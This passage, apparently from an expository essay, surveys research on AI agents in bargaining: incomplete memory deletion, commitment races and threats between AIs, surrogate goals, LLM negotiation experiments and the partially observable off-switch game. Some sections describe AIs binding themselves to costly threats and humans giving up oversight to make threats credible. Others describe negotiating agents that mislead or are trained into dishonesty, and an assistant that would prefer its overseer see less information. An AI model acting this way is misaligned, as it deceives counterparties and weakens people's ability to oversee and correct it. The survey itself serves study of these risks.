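The ranges cover the three sets of tasks. Deleting the stored memory made no difference because the fact remained elsewhere in the session. An instruction to forget made the agent less likely to mention the fact, but the six questions always recovered it. The last column matters most for bargaining. The agents never mentioned the withdrawn preference, yet most still acted on it. A negotiating agent could likewise use a secret that it no longer reveals.

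Replaying returns the agent to its state just before it read the fact, then repeats the later steps without that fact. If the fact arrived at step 91 of 100, only ten steps have to be repeated. Replaying can't undo an email the agent has already sent. The main tests used a small model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, and Yao and colleagues found the same pattern with two other small models.

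Mainstream memory systems with newer models also do badly. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, made 135 requests to forget in simulated conversations. To pass, a system had to remove the requested information, resist attempts to extract it, keep unrelated memories and still be able to learn similar facts. The best combination of system and model passed two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most combinations passed none. Many systems had no way to delete anything and stored the request as another message. Others deleted too much, including a street address that nobody had asked them to forget.

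Removing every copy of a statement may not be enough, because other records can imply it. A contract might name a firm, a public filing might name the firm's owner, and a dinner booking might name the owner's spouse. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) planted 456 secrets in long conversations, along with indirect evidence for each. After they deleted the messages that stated a secret and everything derived from them, a model could still work out 85–99% of the secrets from the remaining evidence. When the same model first chose ten more messages to delete for each secret, it could still work out 39–76%. These figures are close to the worst case, because the researchers gave the model the relevant records. An assistant searching its own memory recovered far fewer secrets, so a test that only questions the assistant would overstate how well deletion worked.

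*Forget the Lineage* (2026) proposes encrypting each summary with a key that depends on the keys of all the messages it draws on. Destroying one message's key then makes every summary based on that message unreadable. But when a typical summary drew on more than a hundred messages, forgetting 1% of the messages erased 74.8% of the summaries and other derived memories.

An inventor should therefore not rely on a buyer's ordinary assistant to inspect her process and delete it afterwards. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, deleting the stored memory left the fact recoverable at least 86% of the time, about twice the 43% risk she could accept. NDAI agreements avoid this problem by using an agent only for the negotiation and deleting its whole session if there is no deal. They still depend on the hardware, but the program doesn't have to find every trace of one fact among memories that have to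 be kept.

### Planning for an agent that forgets

Forgetting also makes it harder to work out what an agent should do. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be pictured as a driver who passes identical exits and can't remember how many she has passed. There are three exits. Leaving at either of the first two scores 0, leaving at the third scores 10, and passing all three scores 1.

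A driver with a good memory takes the third exit and gets 10. The forgetful driver has to follow the same rule at every exit. If she always leaves she gets 0, and if she never leaves she gets 1. If she continues with probability c each time, she expects

c³ + 10c²(1 − c).

This is highest, at 1.83, when c is 20/27, or about 74%. Forgetting loses her most of the prize, and her best strategy is to choose at random. A lone decision-maker with perfect recall never needs to randomise.

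Real problems have many such decisions, and a change to one rule affects situations throughout the plan. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large problem quickly. Tewolde and colleagues tried eight methods on 61 problems, some of them about privacy and the testing of AI agents. A commercial program that searches for the best plan finished only 17. Faster methods, which look for a plan that no small adjustment would improve, finished most of the 61. In the reported cases where the best plan was known, their plans were equally good, but Tewolde and colleagues built examples in which these methods settle on a far worse one.

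## When both sides try to bind themselves first

Software that can prove it has forgotten a secret may also be able to prove that it can't back down. In the examples so far, usually only one side could bind itself, as when one driver threw out the steering wheel while the other could still steer. When both sides can bind themselves, each has a reason to go first, and they may end up bound to incompatible positions.

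### Two drivers with the same device

Suppose each car in Chicken has a switch that locks it on a straight course. Each driver decides whether to press the switch without knowing the other's decision, and then both see which cars are locked. A driver who can still steer swerves if the other car is locked. If neither car is locked, both drivers choose at random as in the original game, which gives each an expected payoff of −0.1.

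| | B locks | B does not lock |
|---|---|---|
| A locks | −10, −10 | +1, −1 |
| A does not lock | −1, +1 | −0.1, −0.1 |

The drivers are now playing another game of Chicken, one step earlier. It has one equilibrium in which only A locks and another in which only B does, and the payoffs again don't determine which to expect.

In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver locks with the same probability b. Locking gives A an average payoff of (1 − b) − 10b = 1 − 11b. Not locking gives her −b − 0.1(1 − b) = −0.1 − 0.9b. She is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so b = 1.1/10.1, or about 0.109. Each driver's average payoff is then about −0.20.

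Both cars are locked, and so crash, in 1.2% of encounters. Neither is locked in 79% of encounters, and 1% of those end in a crash, which adds 0.8 percentage points. The total chance of a crash is therefore about 2%, compared with 1% without the switches. A driver with the only switch could get +1, but when both drivers have one, each expects almost 0.1 less than if neither did.

The drivers are more cautious when a crash would be worse, but the switches still double its probability. If a crash meant a loss of 100, the switches would raise the probability from 0.01% to 0.02%. Making the switches unreliable wouldn't reduce the risk either. If each worked only half the time, the drivers would press them twice as often, and the risk would still be 2%.

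Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, found the same pattern among negotiators who can bind themselves at little cost and without fail. Ruling out choices that can't be best leaves three outcomes: one side takes the whole gain, the other side takes it, or there is a high probability of conflict.

### Commitment races

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that advanced AI systems could face this situation on a much larger scale. In a commitment race, each party hurries to bind itself before it learns that another has done so. Kokotajlo considers agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse, and makes threats if it expects others to give in. It therefore gains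 by binding itself before others do, and loses by learning that another agent is already bound.

The outcome of a race depends on the order in which agents learn about each other, rather than the order in which they commit. Even if two agents bind themselves years apart, their commitments can still conflict if neither knew of the other's. Each would do better if both took time to think, but each wants to commit before the other decides what to do, so they may bind themselves while they still understand very little.

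Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

The two definitions often agree, but they can differ. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, and B can use at most 50. An equal split gives the highest product, 50 × 50, so the Nash solution gives each side 50. A could get at most 100 and B at most 50, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the units in that ratio, giving A 67 and B 33. If A is bound to insist on 67 and B on 50, their demands add up to 117, and each regards the other as a bully.

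Costly threats are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo suggests they may not be as rare among AIs, because people have trouble binding themselves, whereas an AI might only have to alter its code. He also suggests that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against and may care less about their reputation. He says he isn't certain the problem is a big one.

Human supervision could make it harder for an AI to bind itself, because a supervisor might reverse the commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that this gives people a reason to hand decisions to AI agents and give up the power to intervene. A government that wanted its threats to be believed might remove the person who could stop it from carrying out a disastrous one.

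### Updateless agents

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its information, even when that information favours another act. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $1,000, but only if he predicts the agent would have paid after heads.

Once the coin has landed heads, paying loses $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 1,000 − ½ × 100 = $450 on average, and refusing is worth nothing, so an updateless agent pays. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and thinks agents have strong incentives to do it early.

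In Chicken, suppose other drivers can predict an updateless driver's policy. If she would swerve on seeing a locked car, they lock theirs and she gets −1. If she would go straight whatever she saw, most of them yield, but a share r don't. Going straight is then worth 1 − 11r to her, which is better than −1 if r is below 2/11, or about 18%.

A driver who starts out believing that r is 5% will go straight, even if she later sees a locked car coming towards her. Two drivers with this belief will crash. A driver who starts out believing that r is 30% will swerve, and anyone who knows this can exploit her.

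The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that an updateless agent never has to avoid information, since it can learn anything and still act as its earlier self would have wanted. The researcher Martín Soto, who criticised updatelessness in 2024, agrees, but he thinks the problem lies in the earlier self's choice of which information should affect its later actions. A driver who lets her actions depend on what the other driver does avoids some crashes, but she also gives that driver power over her.

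Soto argues that if she learns everything first and then decides what to use, she only moves the problem to that decision. If the decision depends on what she has learned, the other driver can still influence it. Otherwise, she has fixed her policy in advance, using beliefs that may be badly wrong. No rule for choosing what to use works well for every set of starting beliefs.

Thinking can create the same difficulty. A driver who works out what her opponent will probably do has learned something about him, and may lose bargaining power as a result. An agent that worries about this may commit itself after a few seconds' thought, before noticing the dangers.

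Greater intelligence may not solve the problem, because the other side may be more intelligent too. Soto compares the problem to a player facing a copy of themselves at the board game Go, which doesn't get easier as the player improves. He acknowledges that agents may learn which kinds of information are usually safe, which could prevent many conflicts in practice.

One response to Soto's argument was that an agent could discourage others from binding themselves without always matching them. Suppose A goes straight with probability s when she sees that B's car is locked. Locking is then worth 1 − 11s to B. If s is above 10%, that is less than the −0.1 he would get in the original game. If B locks anyway and s is just above 10%, A expects about −1.9 instead of the −1 she would get by swerving. So the policy works only if B knows about it before he locks, and A has to adopt it without knowing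 whether he will.

### Refusing to model each other

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that intelligent agents don't have to rush to commit. An agent can take as long as it likes to choose a commitment, provided it doesn't simulate the other side until it has finished. If both sides do this, neither gains by binding itself early, because the other won't see the commitment in time to be influenced by it. Each then has to choose a demand that will probably be compatible with the other's unseen demand, which favours asking for about half.

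The article adds a graduated penalty in case the demands overlap. Suppose each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other has above 49%, plus another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each penalty reduces the other side's share, which increases the penalty that side imposes in return, until both are left with 47%. More generally, two equal demands of d% leave each side with (200 − 3d)%.

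| Each side demands | Each side ends up with |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 47% |
| 55% | 35% |
| 60% | 20% |

The extra half-point discourages greedy demands. Suppose B demands 70% and limits A to 30%. If A only cut B back to 49%, B would do no worse than by asking for 49%, and would get 70% if A were timid. But A is 21 points short of 51%, so A destroys another 10.5 points and leaves B with 38.5%. B then does better by demanding 70% than 49% only if the chance that A will settle for 30% is above one in three.

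People who commit without seeing the other side's commitment often ask for half. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs of participants divide €12. Both first committed to a minimum share, and then one of them, the proposer, suggested a division. If the minimums were incompatible, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. Most participants committed to about half, and in later rounds the pairs lost almost none of the money. Without commitments, responders often rejected small offers, even in the later rounds.

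The result is encouraging, but an equal split of cash is an unusually obvious answer. Based on the theory, Chlaß and Miettinen had predicted that responders would instead demand €10, because a self-interested proposer can wait to see the responder's minimum and so gains nothing by committing. Agents that follow the theory more closely than people do might behave less fairly.

If one side looks, the outcome depends on when it looks. A side that looks only after the other has committed can take no more than what is left, so someone who has demanded 49% loses little. But if A learns of B's demand for 70% before committing, A may give in. B then has a reason to make such demands whenever A is likely to look, or to guess B's demand by thinking about B.

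Different ideas of fairness cause trouble even if nobody looks. Suppose A is bound to demand 67 and B to demand 50, as in the example with the two bargaining solutions, and both use the graduated penalty. The penalty prevents an all-out war, but A ends up with 33 and B with 17, so half of the 100 units are still lost. Each would have done better by accepting the other's idea of fairness, which would have given A 50 or B 33.

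The article's author later found a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent could make an exception and yield to anyone who had bound himself before realising that the agent would do so. If agents make this exception, those who bind themselves in ignorance win again, and the race to bind oneself first may return. The exception can seem harmless because it gives nobody who knows about it a reason to bind himself. The author still thinks the graduated penalty could stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

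### Commitments that come back

Agents that can't avoid binding themselves too early might leave themselves time to withdraw. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may make the demand before either finds out.

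Each AI could promise to withdraw if their demands clash. But as DiGiovanni points out, the other side could then exploit the promise by demanding more, so each may prefer to stay bound. A rule for withdrawal has to specify which side gives way.

The boomerang protocol is a proposal to do this by order of arrival. It requires a register that everyone trusts to record when each commitment was made, such as a blockchain or an international body. In Chicken, it would work as follows:

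1. A publishes a commitment to go straight, and B publishes the same commitment a second later. Neither is binding for the first minute.
2. During that minute, each sends the register a coded decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and reveals it only after the deadline.
3. B, who published later, may send the decision "withdraw if A keeps hers". A may not make her decision depend on B's.
4. A keeps her commitment, B's is withdrawn, and B swerves.

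The decisions have to stay secret until the deadline, or the drivers would race to announce that they were keeping their commitments. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment it concerns. If A told B that she was keeping hers, he could cancel it.

If A and B are equally likely to publish first, and whoever publishes later always withdraws, they never crash and each gets 0 on average, which is better than the −0.20 they expect with the locking switches. But if B publishes later, he could still keep his commitment in the hope that A will withdraw hers. If she did, his commitment would stand and she would get −1, so she should keep hers if she thinks the chance that he keeps his is below 2/11, or about 18%.

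An extra rule lets the parties replace a hasty result with a better one. Suppose swerving would cost B 20 in ruined paintwork, while A would gain 10 by proving her courage. B offers to stop, declare A the braver driver and pay her 1 if she stops too. The rule lets A make her decision conditional on B keeping this promise. A then gets 11, and B loses 1 instead of 20.

The protocol still starts with a race, because publishing first is an advantage. Its author thinks the hardest part is persuading people to use the register, because a driver who binds herself elsewhere avoids the waiting period. She might also hire a trustworthy agent to submit her decision and keep the code secret. She could then announce the decision early, and B couldn't prove to the register that he knew it. A driver who expects many more encounters might accept a crash to build a reputation for never withdrawing.

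### Disclosure to a committed partner

Parties may also fight because one of them has information it can't safely reveal. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of a country that could avoid a war by proving its strength, but doing so would expose a weak point.

Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Country B wins a war 70% of the time if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak, so fighting is worth 60 to a strong B and 20 to a weak one. Country A thinks there is only a 20% chance that the army is strong, so it offers 20, which B accepts if it is weak. If B is strong, it rejects the offer and they fight, with B expecting 60 and A expecting 20. Both would prefer a split that gives B 70 and A 30.

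B could let in A's inspectors, but they would also learn which of two sites is B's weak point. If a surprise attack there would reduce B's payoff by 15, a strong B would get 70 − 15 = 55 by admitting the inspectors, so it would rather fight and get 60.

Now suppose each country acts through a program that the other can read. B can write its program to admit the inspectors only if A's program is bound to offer 70 to a strong B and not to attack the weak point. Both countries then gain 10 when B is strong. An ordinary promise to disclose would not achieve this, because B would have no protection once A knew where to attack.

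If each program waits to see whether the other will cooperate, neither may ever finish. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, a program usually simulates the other and cooperates if the other does, but occasionally cooperates without checking. Because each simulation can start several more, the programs use a shared source of random numbers to skip the check at the same time, which ensures that the process ends. However, a dishonest program can sometimes exploit the unchecked cooperation.

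The programs also have to reveal their strategies without giving away their secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a secure box where they can read each other's full code. If a copy tries to send out information that the other side has refused to disclose, the box deletes everything. This would need protected hardware or cryptography of the kind used for selling an invention, and a way to prove that the code in the box is the code that will act. They acknowledge that neither AI systems nor human institutions were transparent enough for this at the time.

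Even with perfect transparency, the parties can disagree about which outcome to choose. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that their method can support any feasible outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. In the example, a strong B could get anything between 60 and 80. If A's program is bound to offer 65 and B's is bound to accept no less than 75, the parties will still fight.

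### Making the clash less costly

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over territory could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as the war would have. They don't have to give up their claims or agree on what is fair, and both avoid the damage a war would do.

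*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the idea to programs that can read each other's code. Suppose Ann and Ben send AI assistants to arrange a meeting. Monday is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Ben, Tuesday 1 to Ann and 3 to Ben, and Wednesday 1 to each. If they don't agree on a day, both get nothing. Ann's assistant may insist on Monday because it expects Ben's to yield, while Ben's insists on Tuesday for the same reason.

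Ann and Ben could each use a renegotiation program instead. The program first works out what would happen under the original strategies. If those strategies would clash and the other side also has a renegotiation program, the two programs compare the alternatives they would accept. If both accept Wednesday, Ann and Ben get 1 each. If the other side doesn't renegotiate, the program carries out its original strategy.

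Ann can accept Wednesday without weakening her position. Ben would get 1 on Wednesday, the same as if he gave in and met on Monday, so her offer gives him no reason to hold out. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove a general version of this result. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without making somebody else worse off. Under the paper's assumptions, each party is always willing to use a program that guarantees it at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. For Ann and Ben, that is 1 each. The theorem doesn't guarantee more, so they may still miss out on an outcome where one of them gets 3.

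The parties could also disagree about which alternative to accept. To make this less likely, each program lists a set of acceptable outcomes, and the programs choose one from the overlap. Each list can depend on the other, so a program can include Wednesday when nothing better is available and leave it out when Monday is available.

### When a milder conflict encourages harder bargaining

People may take more risks if they know a clash will do less harm. Suppose the drivers with locking switches fit bumpers that reduce the harm of a crash from 10 to 5. The table uses the same calculation as before.

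| | Chance of a crash | Each driver expects |
|---|---|---|
| No bumpers | 2.0% | −0.20 |
| Bumpers, and nobody changes how they drive | 2.0% | −0.10 |
| Bumpers, and both drivers adapt | 7.7% | −0.38 |

With bumpers, each driver locks the steering 23% of the time instead of 11%, and drivers who can still steer take more risks. The bumpers would halve the expected loss if everyone drove as before, but they nearly double it once drivers adapt. A good enough alternative avoids this problem. For example, if the cars could make both drivers swerve whenever they would otherwise crash, both would lock every time and lose nothing.

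DiGiovanni therefore considers two conditions on an agent's demands. Under participation independence, the agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side had refused to take part in the safer arrangement. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known about that refusal in advance. An agent that demands 60% whether or not the other side takes part satisfies participation independence. It violates foreknowledge independence if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the other side would refuse. Researchers haven't settled whether both conditions are necessary.

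Another way to reduce the harm from a threat is to give an agent a surrogate goal, something new to care about that others will threaten instead. Suppose the racketeer threatens to burn $500 worth of a shopkeeper's stock unless she pays $100. She could have an AI negotiate for her and design it to treat the burning of an empty crate as slightly worse than the loss of the stock. If the crate is no harder to burn, the racketeer will threaten to burn that instead. He can demand the same $100 and expect the same response, but if he carries out the threat, she loses only a crate.

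The racketeer has to believe that the AI will pay as readily to save the crate. He may also worry that she will bargain harder because the threat no longer frightens her. DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments.

The theorem about renegotiation programs depends on assumptions that may not hold in a real commitment race. It assumes that the parties choose their programs independently, but in a race each may hope to influence the other by committing first. It also assumes that a party doesn't expect others to punish it for being willing to renegotiate, and that each can verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments.

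According to DiGiovanni, unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't need simultaneous choices, but he wants to check this more precisely. He also says that the 2024 algorithm needs revision because its fallback is unconditional, which gives the other side an incentive to demand more.

He expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but warns that early decisions could prevent this. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. That is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but it would stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal if nobody was available to approve it. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach a human. The exception would need careful limits, since an AI could misjudge whether a new goal was really a surrogate.

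## Deciding what an AI agent should be told

Anyone who deploys an AI agent to bargain has to decide what it should know and how it may bind itself. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let about seventy people use agents based on its Claude models to buy and sell for them. The people described what they wanted and the prices they hoped for, then left the bargaining to the agents, which closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total.

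*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) uses this experiment to introduce a problem with delegated bargaining. Suppose a buyer hopes to pay $500 for something but would go up to $1,000. Her agent may need to know the higher figure to decide when to walk away, but if the seller's agent learns it, the price will probably rise.

A buyer who can pay more than $500 could tell her agent that $500 is her limit, since it can't reveal or concede money it doesn't know she has. Suppose the seller's lowest acceptable price is either $400 or $700, and the agents settle halfway between that price and the most the buyer's agent will pay.

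| Seller's lowest price | Agent told $1,000 | Agent told $500 |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | Pays $700, so she gains $300 | Pays $450, so she gains $550 |
| $700 | Pays $850, so she gains $150 | No sale |

She does better by telling the agent $500 if the chance that the seller would accept $400 is above 37.5%. As with Schelling's board of directors, this works only if the seller believes the limit is fixed. The example also assumes that agents make good use of what they know, and recent experiments suggest they often don't.

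### Haggling over rice and soap

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had two copies of the same language model bargain over ten cheap goods, such as a kilogram of rice or a bar of soap. Each agent had a limit price at which it could trade on the open market instead. For rice, the seller's limit was a random figure between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00, so a sale could always benefit both.

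The agents negotiated for up to six rounds, and in each round they simultaneously sent each other a message and a price. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The researchers varied who knew whose limit, and an agent that didn't know the other's limit knew only its range. They ran 80 trials of each arrangement with each of five models. The table shows the average share of the possible gain that went to the buyer and then the seller, counting failed negotiations as zero.

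| Model | Each knows the other's limit | Only the seller knows the other's | Only the buyer knows the other's | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.70, 0.29 | 0.32, 0.68 | 0.53, 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.69, 0.28 | 0.35, 0.64 | 0.52, 0.46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.53, 0.46 | 0.66, 0.33 | 0.37, 0.62 | 0.49, 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.59, 0.41 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.44, 0.56 |
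| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.56, 0.43 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.35, 0.64 | 0.40, 0.60 |

When only one side knew the other's limit, the uninformed side took more than half of the gain with every model. Suppose the seller's limit is $1.60, the buyer's is $2.60, and only the seller knows both. The seller could hold out for nearly $2.60, but at the average split for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the price would be only about $1.90.

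When an agent learned its opponent's limit but the opponent stayed ignorant of the agent's, the agent's share fell with every model (middle columns compared with the last). It fell by 15 to 19 percentage points for sellers and by 6 to 21 for buyers.

### Why the informed agents did badly

Miceli-Barone and colleagues think informed agents concede towards the uninformed side's ambitious opening price. A buyer who knows only the range has a reason to open low, because the seller's limit might be at the bottom of that range. An experiment that fixed the opening prices would test this explanation more directly.

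The informed agents did try to exploit their position. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, rated their honesty from 0 to 4, where 2 meant keeping quiet without misleading anyone, and they averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. The uninformed agents were slightly more trusting than neutral, but the researchers conclude that the misleading claims were not convincing enough to move the price. One passage in the paper instead attributes the uneven prices to the uninformed side's trust, which can't be right because the uninformed buyers paid less, and trust should have made them pay more.

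This effect differs from the advantage of ignorance in game theory. In the card game, A gains by not looking because B knows that A hasn't looked, which changes B's best reply. In the haggling experiment, the researchers assigned the ignorance, and the informed side's best reply was to take advantage of it. The researchers also didn't tell the uninformed agent that the other side knew its limit, so an informed seller could have bargained as if it knew nothing without the buyer being able to tell. Neyman's argument implies that such hidden knowledge can't hurt a player who uses it well, so the informed agents must have used it badly. If they stopped making that mistake, their opponents would lose the advantage.

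### Training a seller for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also showed how quickly the advantage can disappear. They used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, as the seller, rewarding it for higher profits. The buyer was an untrained copy of the same model that didn't know the seller's limit. Before the seller was trained, the buyer kept 0.63 of the gain. Afterwards it kept about 0.12 with one training method. With the other it kept −0.03, so on average it paid slightly more than its own limit. No training run took more than a day on eight processors.

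With the harsher method, buyers who knew the seller's limit lost almost as much as those who didn't, so telling the buyer more would not have protected it. A simple program that blocked any price above the buyer's limit would have prevented the worst deals.

The trained sellers became less honest and made fewer sales, but still earned more. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, the results favoured sellers and fewer negotiations succeeded. The total gain fell by up to 0.14 when at least one side didn't know the other's limit. A deployer who trains an agent only for profit may therefore get one that takes more from weak opponents and wastes more of the possible gain when negotiating with agents like itself.

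### Understanding the other side without profiting

Other experiments suggest that agents often understand their opponents but fail to use what they know. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The researchers scored each agent's result from 0, no better than walking away, to 1, its ideal deal.

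When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The buyer's gain is too large to be due to chance, but the seller's loss might be. Sellers used the list to offer buyers what they wanted and seldom got anything in return. The final price also followed the first price proposed much more closely than how much either side cared about price, which fits the explanation for the haggling results.

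The informed agents understood the list, and in their written reasoning they identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. Making both agents state before each offer what they would give and what they wanted in return didn't help, and among informed pairs it raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20%.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a similar gap in games including a form of poker. They used simple statistical models to read a language model's estimate of a hidden fact, such as an opponent's card, from its internal activity. Acting optimally on these estimates would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) reports that seeing an opponent's messages did not help agents work out what kind of opponent they faced or earn more.

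### A different opponent

These weaknesses vary between models, so a deployer can't assume that the next opponent will share them. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer who knew how much customers would want and a seller who didn't. When the same model played both sides, the informed buyer took an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. When the best models from different companies played each other, swapping their roles changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points.

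Liang and Xu also varied how much each agent was supposed to lose by waiting, and told both agents these figures. In their main design, differences in these losses explained 90% of the variation in shares that they could trace to the conditions they set. A buyer who needs a part by Friday could therefore try telling her agent that she can wait until the end of the month. However, a real seller would have reason to doubt her agent's patience, whereas the agents in the experiment were told of each other's patience as a fact.

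The newest models respond to information in very different ways. Erdogan and colleagues tested ten of them, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, by giving all the agents in a market either rough or exact information about one another. With rough information, agents in the trading game learned how the other agent ranked the goods by value, agents in bargaining learned whether any price would suit both sides, and agents in the auction learned the order of the buyers' values and the sellers' costs.

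| | Rough information | Exact information |
|---|---|---|
| Trading goods: GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% of possible gains | 90.8% |
| Trading goods: Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction: Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction: Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Bargaining over a price: GPT-6 Sol | Score of 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Bargaining over a price: Grok 4.7 | Score of 0.71 | 0.17 |

In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each named one price and couldn't revise it. When they knew everyone's exact values, they demanded better prices for themselves, and many profitable sales failed.

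The bargaining score is 1 for an equal split and 0 for no deal. A split of 95 to 5 would score 0.19, so exact information made Grok 4.7's results extremely uneven. Those results are closer to what game theory predicts than an equal split is, because an agent that makes the last offer and knows the other side's limit can demand almost everything. They are a reason not to expect an informed opponent to be generous, but they don't replicate the haggling experiment with newer models, because both sides had the information here.

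### Agents that decide whether to look

In all these experiments the researchers decided what the agents knew. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) instead let four models choose whether to check safety evidence before launching a system, such as one for detecting fraud. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed launch lost 150, and cancelling scored zero.

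If p is the chance of a problem that would make the launch fail, launching without checking earns 100 − 250p points on average. Checking, and cancelling if there is a problem, earns 100(1 − p) before deducting anything for the check itself. The check is therefore worth 150p, or 15 points when p is 10% and 105 when it is 70%. Its value rises sevenfold between those two levels of risk, but no model's chance of checking rose by more than 21 percentage points.

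The severity of the possible problem and the cost of looking affected the models' choices much more. In a smaller set of scenarios, all four models always looked when looking was free and created no further duties. When looking cost 60 points, they looked between 18% and 72% of the time. A duty to fix any problem they found did little to discourage them, unless looking could also lead to cancellation. Another model classified their stated reasons and found no case of strategic ignorance.

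Nobody responds to the choice in this experiment, so it doesn't test ignorance as a bargaining move. A closer test would have language models play the Copenhagen game, in which a player can openly refuse to read a demand. Tafveez's results do show that a deployer who makes evidence hard to obtain may unintentionally end up with an uninformed agent.

### An assistant with the same goal

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) model a person and an AI assistant who receive the same payoff but each see only part of the situation. The assistant can act, switch itself off, or ask the person, who then approves or stops the action. If the two follow the best joint plan, giving either one more information never lowers the payoff.

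But the person may not think about why the assistant is asking, and then knowing more can hurt them both. The next table uses the paper's payoffs with an invented story about a company's orders. A manager sees the type of order, her assistant sees whether the supplier is reliable, and all six cases are equally likely. Not placing an order is worth 0.

| | Reliable supplier | Unreliable supplier |
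|---|---|---|
| Routine order | +1 | +1 |
| Ambitious order | +2 | −3 |
| Order that breaks company rules | −4 | −4 |

The manager judges each type of order by its average payoff. She approves routine orders and rejects both ambitious orders, which average −½, and orders that break the rules. The assistant can do no better than ask her every time, which gives an average payoff of (1 + 1)/6 = ⅓.

Now suppose the request form shows her only whether an order breaks the rules. Orders that don't break them average +¼, so she approves all of those. The assistant expects this, asks her only when the supplier is reliable, and drops the rest itself. The average payoff rises to (1 + 2)/6 = ½.

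The manager does worse with the fuller form because she rejects ambitious orders to avoid unreliable suppliers, which the assistant could have screened out. The assistant would therefore choose the vaguer form if it could, even though its goals are identical to hers.

There are better solutions than hiding the type of order. If the manager understood that the assistant asked only about reliable suppliers, she could see the type and still get ½. If the form also showed whether the supplier was reliable, and she used that information, she could approve every worthwhile order and get (1 + 1 + 2)/6 = ⅔.

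Hiding information is also risky if the assistant's goal is slightly wrong. Suppose ambitious orders lower the manager's payoff by an extra x that the assistant doesn't count. The vaguer form then gives the manager (3 − x)/6, which is less than the original ⅓ if x is above 1. She would find this hard to notice, because the form no longer shows her which orders are ambitious.

Better information can reduce the user's control even when it raises the payoff. In another of Garber and colleagues' examples, an assistant has one of two types of code for deleting files, and the wrong type can crash the user's computer. If the user knows only the first digit of her system's version number, the assistant always asks before running the code, and the average payoff is 1. If she knows the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type without asking, which raises the average to 4/3. But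 in one case out of six, the assistant runs code that doesn't suit her system, and she has no chance to stop it.

Requiring the assistant to ask every time would lower the average only to 7/6. If it also told her the type of code each time, the average would rise to 5/3. Designers should therefore make an assistant report what it knows when it asks for approval, instead of letting it decide how much the person sees. Garber and colleagues assume that asking takes no time or effort, but a busy manager might still want to let the assistant handle minor orders alone.

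### Checks before sending an agent to bargain

The buyer with the $1,000 limit could work through four checks in order:

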